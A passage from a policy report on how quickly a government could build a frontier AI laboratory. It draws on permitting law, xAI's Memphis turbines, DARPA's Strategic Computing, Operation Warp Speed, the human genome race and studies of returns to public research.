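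The county health department accepted that turbines staying less than a year needed no permit. But the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP, counted 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025 and argued that the Clean Air Act required permits before any of them ran. The NAACP gave notice in June that it intended to sue. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, about six months after xAI applied. According to the law center, a federal rule of January 2026 confirmed that portable turbines need permits too.

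NEPA played no part in this dispute because Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from it in 1974. If xAI had waited for its air permit before starting the turbines, full operation might have taken about ten months instead of four. The company could have run some of the chips on grid power in the meantime.

The Energy Department's plan for Idaho gives a rough way to divide the remaining difference. It allows 6 to 18 months for permits, finance, design and equipment orders, then one to two years for construction, according to Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*. The total of 18 to 42 months is 14 to 38 months longer than Memphis took. Even if permits took up the whole first phase, they would explain less than half of that gap, and building from the ground up would explain the rest. Permits probably account for much less, because developers arrange finance,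 design and equipment in the same months.

These planning figures leave out the time the department takes to choose a developer, which was about eight months at Paducah. They also assume the developer can get power equipment. Portsmouth's contracted capacity is more than 50 times what xAI's first 100,000 chips needed, and no company could supply that much power with trailer-mounted turbines. A state project could copy the fastest part of the Memphis approach by taking over an empty factory with a good grid connection, though few such buildings are large enough for a frontier training center.

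### Changes in the law since 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on data center permits that covers, among others, projects needing more than 100 megawatts. It told agencies to look for exclusions they could use and to offer suitable federal land. It also set a presumption that federal loans and grants worth less than half of a project's cost do not trigger NEPA. This would help a subsidized company but not a laboratory that the government paid for in full.

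The Council on Environmental Quality had already withdrawn its government-wide NEPA regulations that April, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The Energy Department moved most of its procedures from binding rules into guidance at the end of June. Since 2023, agencies have also been able to adopt one another's exclusions. The Institute for Progress wanted the department to exclude early design work, buying materials, and projects on land disturbed by earlier construction from environmental review.

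In February 2026 the department created an exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors. This might eventually help Savannah River, where the plan is to start with gas and move to nuclear power. An exclusion for a gigawatt campus would be harder to defend in court, because the department would have to show that such projects normally have no significant effect. The Army Corps has a quick general permit for commercial buildings, but it covers the loss of at most half an acre of wetland or stream.

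The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* may matter more than any of these. An appeals court had faulted the review of an 88-mile railway in Utah for not fully studying the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0. They told judges to defer substantially to agencies and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. The decision makes lawsuits harder to win, and agencies that rely on it can write shorter studies. But a gas plant built to power one data center might not count as a separate project.

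Congress could make these changes more durable. In December 2025 the House voted 221–196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would give opponents 150 days to sue and limit judges' power to block projects. The bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and leading Democrats there suspended talks that month after the administration halted offshore wind projects. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

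### The case for review in Memphis, Piketon and Paducah

People who live near these projects have practical reasons to want a study before construction starts. xAI's Memphis data center is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with several other industrial polluters. Gas turbines emit formaldehyde and the nitrogen oxides that form smog, and xAI switched its turbines on without the hearing that a six-month permit process would have given residents.

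The Energy Department's sites have a worse history. In 2019 a school district near Portsmouth closed a middle school after researchers reported traces of enriched uranium there. A large plume of contaminated groundwater lies under the Paducah area, and the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, ABC News reported. Residents can reasonably ask whether heavy construction would disturb the contamination, and they have little reason to trust the department if it said construction was safe.

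Local governments sometimes approve agreements before people have time to ask questions. On November 18, 2026, the commissioners of Pike County, home to the Portsmouth site, approved a preliminary agreement with SB Energy that negotiators had finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026). The company would pay up to $1.5 billion in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. The agreement is not binding, and Pike County (2026) invited public comment before signing a final one.

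Delay also postpones local jobs. SB Energy expects about 2,500 permanent jobs at Portsmouth, and many people in Pike County want them. Opponents can use a lawsuit over paperwork to stop a project they dislike for other reasons. The argument for review is strongest for air permits and contaminated ground, where a study can change how a company builds, and weaker for a multi-year environmental impact statement on a clean industrial site.

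Some people around Oak Ridge want to go further than review. Both counties that the city lies in adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, although these do not apply inside the city. Pounds reported that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, has called for an 18-month national pause.

### Whether Congress or the president could exempt a state project

Congress can exempt a project outright and has done so before. In 1973, after litigation had delayed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline for three years, Congress declared that the pipeline needed no further NEPA study and sharply limited lawsuits. In 2023, it approved the remaining permits for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline and barred courts from reviewing them. A 2024 law exempted some subsidized chip factories from NEPA. If Congress funded a state AI laboratory, it could include a similar exemption in the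 funding bill.

A president acting without Congress can do less to speed up reviews and permits. The Institute for Progress pointed to emergency procedures, protections for classified information and a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. Emergency procedures usually replace the normal study with a quicker one. Classification lets an agency keep its study secret, but the agency still has to consider the environmental effects. The species exemption is stronger, because a federal committee must grant it if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. The president can also exempt a federal facility from some Clean Air Act requirements for a year at a time, but not from the national standards for new turbines.

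An exemption from review saves time only if the review is holding up construction. If the builder orders turbines and transformers on the first day, construction of the power plant cannot start until both the review is finished and the equipment has arrived. An exemption then saves only the time by which the review would have outlasted the wait for equipment. If the review takes 24 months and the equipment takes 36, it saves nothing. If the builder will not order equipment until the review is over, an exemption saves all 24 months.

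A private developer may hesitate to spend billions on turbines for a site it might not get. A government could take that risk, as Leslie Groves did when he built factories for several methods at once. It could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders, as the Institute for Progress has recommended for AI data centers in general. Those customers would include utilities and private AI companies, so the government would gain some of its speed by slowing its competitors.

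## DARPA's Strategic Computing program and Operation Warp Speed as exceptions to ordinary rules

An exemption from environmental review removes only one source of delay. Governments have also created organizations that work outside many of the usual rules on hiring, grants and contracts. One of them, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Its Strategic Computing program spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build intelligent machines, but did not succeed. Operation Warp Speed, a temporary partnership between two federal departments, did much better in 2020. Within seven months of its launch, companies had won authorization for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

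### How an ARPA-style agency works

DARPA, which began in 1958 as ARPA, has no laboratories of its own. About 100 program managers choose technical problems and pay universities and companies to work on them. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, the model depends on a flexible organization and on giving these managers the authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively.

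Most research agencies ask outside experts to score proposals and largely follow the scores. A DARPA program manager can back a proposal that most reviewers disliked, set milestones for it, and move the money elsewhere if the work stalls. Managers usually stay three to five years, so they have to work quickly and have no long career at the agency to protect. Under a 1998 law, DARPA can appoint outside scientists and engineers without the usual competition and pay them more than the General Schedule allows.

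Other agencies have copied these features. In 2021, Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, proposed a health version of DARPA with limited terms to maintain urgency and the freedom to stop funding a project at a moment's notice, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*.

An ARPA-style agency also expects most of its projects to fail. Roland and Shiman (2002) suggest in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's failure rate may be about 85 percent. The Energy Department's loan office had a far lower failure rate but became a national scandal. DARPA's failures are mostly small research contracts, which rarely lead to congressional hearings.

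### Evidence from ARPA-E, ARIA and SPRIND

The Energy Department has its own version of DARPA, ARPA-E, which made its first awards in 2009. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, two of Azoulay's co-authors, examined the agency's internal records and found that program directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. The directors used their discretion much as they are meant to under the model.

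Goldstein et al. (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups patented more than every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than applicants ARPA-E had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. The sample was small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already inventive. The study provides modest evidence that the model produces inventions, but little evidence of how fast an agency could complete a large project.

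Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in 2023 with £800 million, has unusually broad exemptions. Parliament freed it from procurement law and freedom-of-information requests, allowed it to tolerate failure, and barred ministers from closing it for ten years. One of its programs, with initial funding of £42 million, aims to cut the cost of AI computing hardware.

Germany founded SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in 2019 as a state-owned company. Ministries kept close control over its spending, so for its first four years it worked under many of the rules it was meant to escape. Parliament loosened that control at the end of 2023, and SPRIND can now pay staff above public-sector scales, carry some money into later years and invest in companies with fewer approvals. Both agencies are too young to judge by whether their technologies succeed, since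 research that began in 2024 would rarely have produced a product by 2026.

### Strategic Computing's plan

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a plan to combine recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics into a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped invent the internet's basic protocols, drew the program as a pyramid. Better chips and design tools at the bottom would make faster computers possible, and those computers would run AI software that could see, understand speech and reason.

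Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products, so he insisted that the program aim for three military applications. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. Each had a timeline with milestones that depended on research nobody had done yet. Japan's Fifth Generation program, a government effort to build intelligent computers, helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

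### What the program delivered

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-wheeled vehicle and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers per hour and could steer around plastic trash cans. But its vision system performed inconsistently from day to day. Shadows, dirt on the road and sunlight reflecting off polished pebbles disrupted it, and no road-following program worked on every kind of road. The Army showed little interest, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

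The pilot's associate produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too. The Navy's system succeeded. By 1987 one part of it, which tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific, did in 90 minutes the work that took the fleet's staff 15 hours. Roland and Shiman give much of the credit to the Navy, which tested the software at its Pacific headquarters and helped improve it. The Army did not play a similar role in developing the vehicle.

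The program produced other valuable results. By 1989 a speech system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. In 1990 the Pentagon used DART, a later project for planning military transport, to move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The program also funded early computers with thousands of processors working in parallel, though their best-known maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994.

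DARPA never achieved the general machine intelligence it had promised. By the end of the 1980s it had turned toward fast scientific computing, and it let Strategic Computing lapse without a public review. Roland and Shiman note that GAO noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not demand an explanation.

### Administrative failure and immature science

Some of the trouble was administrative, and part of that came from ordinary rules that DARPA had once been good at avoiding. In the 1960s and 1970s, a program manager could telephone a researcher and agree on a project before the proposal arrived. After a 1984 law required open competition for most federal contracts, managers had to publish notices, wait for responses and limit contact with possible bidders. Paul Losleben, who managed chip research, told historians that he had twice his old budget but was "accomplishing less" because he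 had lost his freedom to work with researchers.

Because of the delay, Martin Marietta started on the vehicle before most of the university teams that were supposed to supply its vision software had contracts. MIT did not get one until August 1985, almost two years after DARPA announced the program, and three other contractors waited until 1986. Martin Marietta also had to pass public demonstrations every few months, so it relied on equipment it could buy immediately and avoided risky new methods.

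Funding was also unsteady. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million a year from 1986, but automatic budget cuts and a $12 million earmark for a computing center at Syracuse University left it with $104 million that year. The 1987 budget was about the same. As a result, Carnegie Mellon University got one experimental vehicle instead of the five it had proposed.

The short terms of DARPA's managers also hurt Strategic Computing. At least seven people led DARPA during the program's ten years. Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to run the program, all left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. A manager who leaves after four years can finish a small project, but Strategic Computing needed someone to coordinate dozens of projects for a decade. A frontier AI laboratory would need similar continuity.

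Better administration probably would not have produced machine intelligence by 1993. Speech recognition and military planning software met their goals under the same agency and despite the same upheavals, which suggests that the difficulty of the problem mattered a great deal. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had no demonstration schedule to meet, kept working on vision after the Army vehicle project ended, but in 1991 they still thought no single system could handle every road. None of the driverless vehicles in DARPA's 2004 desert race finished, even though computers were far better by then. Japan's Fifth Generation project also fell short, under a different government and different rules.

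Roland and Shiman's main explanation is that Strategic Computing failed to connect its parts. But they add that managers can only connect components that exist, and that the program still had to invent many of its own, whereas the Apollo spacecraft's components mostly existed already. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, similarly concludes that many of the program's goals were premature.

AI companies now have methods that reliably improve their models, so the scientific obstacle is much smaller than it was for Strategic Computing. That program's failure to build intelligent machines is therefore weak evidence that a government would fail today. Its administrative history is more relevant. Congress removed some of DARPA's freedom within a year of the program's start, and the agency's own habits made a long project harder to run.

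### How other transactions work

DARPA ran the first six years of Strategic Computing without the power to enter into "other transactions," one of its best-known tools. Congress gave NASA that power in 1958 and extended it to DARPA in 1989, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021). The whole Defense Department now has it.

Because most procurement regulations do not apply, officials and the company negotiate from scratch over payment, ownership of inventions and the government's right to inspect the company's accounts. This can attract firms that don't want to build a special accounting system or give up rights to their technology to work for the Pentagon.

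GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains the legal limits on these agreements. The Pentagon can use them for research and for prototypes, which can include new military uses of commercial technology. A prototype agreement generally must include a nonprofit research institution or a contractor that does little traditional defense work, unless industry shares the cost. An AI lab would have little trouble meeting this requirement, since the Pentagon counts even Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor. The Pentagon can order production without another competition if it chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds.

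The Pentagon can also work through a consortium, a group of companies and universities interested in one field. A management firm sends the government's request to the members and passes on the money, so officials don't have to find suppliers themselves.

Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements for prototypes and production grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and in April 2025 President Trump told the department to prefer these agreements. But GAO found that the department could not say how many prototypes had led to production, because it did not track ordinary contracts that followed from the prototypes. Its records are therefore not enough to show that the agreements produce better results.

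Results have varied by case. The Army used a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to buy augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft. After technical problems, it scaled the program back and planned a new competition. Of 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, ten planned to return to ordinary contracts for production, partly to see the contractors' costs more clearly.

An AI project could probably start faster with other transaction agreements than with ordinary contracts, but it could still face bid protests. In 2018, Oracle won a protest at GAO against a cloud-computing award that followed a prototype agreement, because the Army had not provided for later production in the original agreement.

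### Operation Warp Speed's parallel bets

The Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. They aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. They backed six companies using three types of vaccine technology, because nobody knew which would work.

Backing six vaccines made it more likely that at least one would succeed. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. The real chances were not independent, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to attack the same protein on the virus. Using three technologies reduced the risk that one shared flaw would make them all fail.

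The companies also overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), some combined or overlapped clinical trial phases, and they began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They still ran the initial safety tests on small groups. The government carried much of the financial risk, so a failed trial would cost a company less than usual.

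The table lists the first production awards, each for 100 million doses, from GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

| Company | Award | Federal development money | When the government paid | US authorization by March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | No | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | Yes | At milestones | December 18, 2020 |
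| Janssen | $1 billion, August 2020 | Yes | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | Yes | At milestones | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Yes | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | Yes | At milestones | None |

The three companies without an authorization by late March 2021 held $4.6 billion of the $8.75 billion in these awards. Few people saw this as a disaster, although it would have been one by the standards critics applied to Solyndra, because the other vaccines worked and the government had said from the start that it was making several bets.

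Officials also helped with practical problems. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders under the Defense Production Act, much as the Manhattan Project had used its AAA rating. Operation Warp Speed asked for 16 Defense Department staff to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own.

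### Costs and GAO's findings

The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The first vaccine received authorization 210 days after the program's announcement, in time for the January target. Production was slower, and by January 31 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, far short of 300 million. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the government had acquired over 673 million doses by September 2021.

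Three departments used other transactions for at least $12.5 billion of pandemic awards by March 2021, and officials gave speed as a major reason, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). Nearly 60 percent of that money passed through one firm that managed a consortium, which made it harder for the public to see which companies received it. GAO made 14 recommendations, including some to improve the public record of these awards.

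The government could also move quickly without an other transaction agreement. The Pentagon bought Moderna's first 100 million doses through an ordinary contract with standard clauses on payment and termination. The regulations already let agencies limit competition when a need is urgent, and the urgency was undisputed in 2020. The emergency, plentiful money and officials' willingness to spend it probably mattered at least as much as the type of agreement.

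Operation Warp Speed also benefited from earlier science. DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its vaccine technology, which uses genetic instructions called messenger RNA. By 2020, vaccine researchers knew roughly what to build and had an accepted way to test it, unlike the researchers in Strategic Computing.

The two departments dissolved the partnership at the end of 2021. GAO warned that the health department still had no strategy to fill the gaps in its workforce when it took over the military's duties.

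### Pfizer and the role of the companies

Pfizer's vaccine was the first to win authorization, although Pfizer took no federal development money. The government promised to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. In return for carrying this risk, Pfizer kept more independence, and its agreement gave the government much less insight into its work than it had with the other five companies, which let officials into their factories to watch for problems.

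This does not show that the subsidies were unnecessary. A guaranteed buyer was enough for Pfizer because it could pay for its own trials and factories, and its German partner, BioNTech, received up to €375 million from the German government. Moderna had never sold a product and also needed help with its costs before it had a vaccine to deliver.

All six companies in Operation Warp Speed kept their own staff and ran their own development. They owned most of the patents and technical knowledge behind the vaccines, so the government could not easily have moved the work elsewhere. Pentagon lawyers negotiated a right to license the technology to another manufacturer if a company could not supply enough doses and stopped production, but officials acknowledged that the transfer might take too long to be worthwhile. The state chose the companies, reduced their risks and cleared obstacles, but it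 did not make the vaccines itself, so Operation Warp Speed was not a government-run project.

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the government define goals and tests, coordinate computing power, protect the labs from spies and fund a few ambitious projects. Laye was "certain" that this would, within a year, produce an AI able to compress ten years of AI research into one.

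Nobody has tried the full plan, and the vaccine program gives little support for that confidence. Vaccine makers risked building factories for a product that failed or that nobody bought. Leading AI companies already have customers and investors, so promises to buy their models would probably change less. Federal help with electricity, equipment and security could be more useful, because companies have trouble arranging these quickly on their own.

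### Budgets and staff compared with a frontier lab

Strategic Computing cost an average of about $91 million a fiscal year. DARPA's budget is now roughly $4 billion a year, spread over some 250 programs, or about $16 million each. A leading AI lab spends more on computing alone than DARPA's entire budget. An ARPA-style agency can make many useful bets with a budget of that size, but it could not pay for a series of frontier training runs.

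Operation Warp Speed had money on the right scale for frontier AI development and committed $13 billion in less than eight months, which is good evidence that the federal government can spend quickly in an emergency. But the money went to companies that already employed the scientists and knew how to run trials and factories. A state that wanted its own frontier lab would have to build comparable capacity or take over a company that has it.

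DARPA has not had to run a laboratory with thousands of engineers. It employs about 220 people, and its special hiring powers help it recruit managers who can judge other people's research. Its success with small teams is little evidence either way about whether it could run such a laboratory.

The ARPA model also suits an earlier stage of research than frontier AI has reached. Azoulay and colleagues think it works best on new technologies that are still developing slowly and that existing institutions handle poorly. Frontier AI is improving fast and attracts enormous private investment. An ARPA-style agency would probably add more by funding neglected alternatives, such as unusual chip designs, than by competing with the labs on what they already do.

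Congress could give DARPA a much larger budget, but the agency might lose its freedom as a result. Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research in the 1980s, turned down Strategic Computing money partly because he feared that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny and opposition. He kept his smaller budget, and the work it paid for helped create the internet.

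## The human genome race and the economics of public and private research

In the late 1990s, a public project and a private company raced to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. This race is the closest precedent for a state AI laboratory competing with private ones. DARPA and Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, paid companies to do the work, so they didn't have to compete with them. The race also left unusually good data on what happens when a company owns research results. Economists have studied the returns on public research money more broadly.

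### Two ways to sequence a genome

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, and laboratories in several other countries joined. The project was only partly government-run. The agencies set the goals and paid most of the American costs, but universities did much of the sequencing under their own management, as did a British center funded mainly by a medical charity.

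In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed Celera to sequence the human genome within three years, according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010).

| | Human Genome Project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1990 | May 1998 |
| First target for finishing | 2005 | 2001 |
| Usual cost figure | $3 billion | $300 million |
| Main sequencing work | From mid-1999 | Nine months in 1999 and 2000 |
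| Draft announced | June 2000 | June 2000 |
| End of sequencing | April 2003 | February 2001 |
| Access to data | Free within 24 hours | Free for academic research, with a license for commercial use |

The public laboratories first cut the DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters and mapped where each piece belonged in the genome. They then broke each piece into short fragments, read the fragments and put them back in order. Mapping made errors less likely but took years.

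Celera skipped the map and instead broke the whole genome into fragments at random, read them, and used computers to find where they overlapped. This is harder because DNA contains many long repeats, so fragments from different places can look as if they belong together. Weitzman reported in *The Celera paper* that Celera had about 300 new sequencing machines that produced 175,000 readings a day. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the public project, notes that the new machines could run around the clock.

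### The public project speeds up

On September 14, 1998, four months after Celera's launch, the public project's planners presented new goals, according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998). They planned to finish by the end of 2003, two years early, and to produce a "working draft" by the end of 2001 (*New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998)). They later moved the draft's deadline up again and completed a rough version in June 2000.

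Many observers credited Celera for the public project's earlier date. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes how the public project responded to Venter's announcement by asking for more money and prioritizing a rough draft. The official account in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* instead attributes the earlier date to better technology, experience from pilot projects and the work of foreign partners.

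Officials had an obvious reason not to credit a rival, but some evidence supports their explanation. The previous plan ran out in 1998, so a new one was due anyway. The agencies had already revised their goals in 1993 because work was going faster than expected. Public laboratories could also buy the new machines.

Celera helps explain why the public project decided to produce a draft. Until then, the project had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. According to Williams, the draft was meant to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible. This mattered much more once a company planned to sell access to the genome. Celera therefore probably made the draft come out earlier, though nobody can say by how many months.

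President Bill Clinton announced the two drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000, with Venter and Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the public project. The announcement presented the race as a tie. The two groups published their drafts in the same week of February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public laboratories spent two more years filling gaps and correcting errors.

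Celera produced its draft 25 months after its launch, while the public project took about ten years. But large-scale public sequencing began only in mid-1999, so both groups did most of their sequencing within about a year. The public project had spent much of the previous nine years on maps, better methods and the genomes of simpler organisms. Celera could start later because much of this groundwork already existed.

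The cost figures have a similar problem, because the $3 billion for the public project covers all of its work over 13 years, while the $300 million for Celera covers little besides one draft. The public draft cost an estimated $300 million worldwide, so the two groups may have spent similar amounts on the same task. The gap in NASA's Falcon 9 cost comparison also became much smaller after analysts corrected it.

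### Celera's use of public data

The public laboratories posted their results within a day, and Celera used them. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's paper, reports that the company read enough DNA to cover the genome 5.11 times on average. Celera then cut the public sequences into 550-letter segments, which covered the genome another 2.9 times, and combined the two sets, so public data made up a little over a third of the total.

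Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that the public data had helped Celera much more than this share suggests. According to The Scientist, they said that the segments, unlike random fragments, fitted together with few gaps, and that Celera therefore had not shown that its own method worked on the human genome. They had reputations to defend, but their objection is sound because the public laboratories had already put those letters in order.

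Later work partly vindicated Celera. In 2001 it assembled the mouse genome from its own data alone. According to *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004), that assembly was better than the published human drafts, so researchers made a new human assembly without the public project's finished sequences, using Celera's data and short readings from the ends of mapped DNA pieces. This shows that the method could work with improved software, but not that Celera could have produced a draft by June 2000 without public data.

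The race cannot show whether private research is faster, because Celera had access to the public project's results as well as its own, and the public project had an eight-year head start. A state AI laboratory would have neither advantage, because it would start behind the leading companies and they do not publish their best methods. If it published its own work, it would help them. The race is better evidence that a public project can change its priorities within months when a competitor appears, provided it already has the laboratories and staff.

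### Research on the genes Celera controlled

From 2001 to 2003, Celera used contracts rather than patents to control commercial use of the genes that it had sequenced but the public project had not. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although they knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

Williams used this episode to test whether ownership of a discovery discourages later research. Celera had controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes, or about 6 percent. For each gene, Williams counted scientific papers on its links to human traits and diseases, and checked whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

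By 2009 Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were used in a test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of this gap existed because public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. After Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

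Two further tests deal with this problem more directly. One followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they entered the public domain. The other looked only at Celera's genes, comparing the 1,047 that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes were released first. The number of new papers soon became similar in the two groups, but scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003, as if those genes had permanently lost a year of research.

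This is strong evidence that even brief restrictions can slow later work. Williams points out that the study does not settle whether Celera's entry helped or hurt research overall, because it does not measure whether the whole genome was sequenced sooner as a result. If Celera's genes were as promising as the rest, a loss of 20 to 30 percent on 6 percent of genes is less than 2 percent of all follow-up research. Getting the entire genome a few months earlier could easily have outweighed that loss.

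A government can also restrict access to results. If a state AI laboratory classified its methods, outside researchers could not build on them, whereas Celera at least let academics use its data.

### Returns on public research money

Three questions are easy to confuse in debates about public research: whether society gains more from public research money than it spends, how much publicly run laboratories produce for their budgets, and how fast a public project reaches a set goal. Most economic studies address social returns, but speed matters most for a state AI project.

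The broadest recent estimate of social returns comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They collected data on research appropriations for five major federal agencies since World War II and used historical records to identify large changes that Congress had not made in response to the economy. They then tracked productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital, over the 15 years after each change.

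Nondefense appropriations that raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear only after eight years or more. Part of it came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems. After removing the effect of this construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1 percent more nondefense research capital raises output by about 0.06 percent. The capital averaged 3.9 percent of national income, so the approximate annual return on an extra dollar is

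0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5.

An extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.50 to output each year, a return of 150 percent. The estimates range from 140 to 210 percent, far above the return on most investments. They depend on a simplified model of the whole economy, and much of the evidence comes from large changes in NASA's budget. Excluding NASA's data, the estimated effect on productivity is similar but less certain.

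The results for defense research were inconclusive. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy limits how far military discoveries spread, and that defense money goes more to developing products than to basic science. Both explanations would apply to a classified AI laboratory, so its supporters could not assume returns of 140 percent.

The study also provides little evidence about how well the government runs research itself, because when Congress added a dollar for nondefense research, agencies spent at most 30 cents of it on work by their own staff. Most of the rest went to companies, universities and contractor-operated centers.

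In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used data on industries in rich countries and on French companies to study whether public money replaces private research or adds to it. Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti and colleagues relied on changes in predicted defense research spending, since military budgets depend largely on strategy and politics.

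Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or company. The extra private research also raised productivity. But Fieldhouse and Mertens found that in the United States, private research grew for several years after an increase in defense research funding and then fell back. If either pattern held in AI, public spending would speed up private labs as well, so a state laboratory would not necessarily gain on them.

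### Wartime contracts and the space race

Crash programs are closer to what supporters of a state AI project have in mind. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that started the atomic research and ran dozens of other programs, including radar and new medical treatments. It worked mostly through contracts with universities and companies. Gross and Sampat think parts of this model are still useful in a crisis but warn against generalizing from World War II.

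In separate work, they found that the places where the agency had paid for research became centers of technology after the war. This long-term benefit does not show how much sooner the wartime inventions arrived. No similar country fought the same war without such an agency, so no comparison is available.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examined the race to the Moon, in which NASA's budget grew eightfold between 1961 and 1966. NASA sent its money to companies that already had the right skills and might have grown without it. To separate the effect of NASA's spending from growth that might have happened anyway, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already worked on those technologies.

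NASA's contractors grew by 35 to 50 percent, but other nearby industries gained little, and productivity did not clearly rise. Whalley said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. Florida State University (2026) puts the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because the estimate fell by four-fifths between an earlier draft and publication. In that draft, Kantor and Whalley (2023) put the gain at $1.60 for each dollar, which they considered similar to the effect of ordinary spending. The lack of evidence that NASA spending did better than other government spending is more reliable than the exact figure, since it holds in both versions.

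Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, found that NASA appropriations raised national productivity after a long delay. Both results could be right, because Kantor and Whalley studied manufacturing in large urban counties and would have missed benefits in other industries.

Apollo shows that a program can do little for the wider economy and still reach a hard goal on time. President John F. Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, before his deadline. Kantor thinks Apollo succeeded by combining existing ideas and speeding up their development. Contractors did most of the work, employing about 90 percent of the program's workforce in 1965.

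### The output of national laboratories

Few economists have measured the productivity of publicly run laboratories. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) studies 23 of the Energy Department's contractor-operated laboratories, including Los Alamos, from 1977 to 1997. During the 1980s Congress made it easier for such laboratories to patent their inventions and license them to companies.

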